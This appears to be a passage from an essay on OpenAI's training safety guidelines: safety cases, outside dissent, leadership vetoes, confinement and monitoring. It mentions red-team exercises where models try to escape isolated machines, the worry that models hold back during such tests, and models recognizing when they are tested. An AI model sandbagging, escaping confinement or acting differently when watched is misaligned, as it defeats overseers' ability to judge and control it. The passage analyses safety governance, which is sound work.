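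The proposal is more binding than an ordinary report. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the team that wrote the case must look for weaknesses in it and write a dissent, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI must begin a plan to pause all affected training.

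The case would cover the model's alignment, its confinement and the monitoring of its actions, so it wouldn't depend on a single test. If nobody can show that a model has good intentions, the developer can still try to show that it couldn't reach the internet or that staff would catch it in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes frontier training on isolated machines without live internet access, while teams of the company's strongest models try to escape. But those models might hold back during the exercise, so tests of confinement may also be unreliable.

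The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines also call for developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set specific thresholds that would block further progress. This is a sensible response to unreliable tests, although the newspaper gives no figures for the thresholds. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, and OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its greater awareness of being tested.

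By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. This comes closer to a scaling condition than most of what developers promised after Anthropic's rewrite, because work stops unless someone makes an adequate case for continuing. It is less precise than a tripwire because reviewers have to judge what counts as adequate.

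In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi thought OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company carried them out in full, but doubted they would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of Zvi's worries was that a list of known risks can leave out the one that matters. An outside critic might notice the omission, and the guidelines call for giving auditors enough access to check a safety case, but the company's own leaders hold the power to veto a training run.
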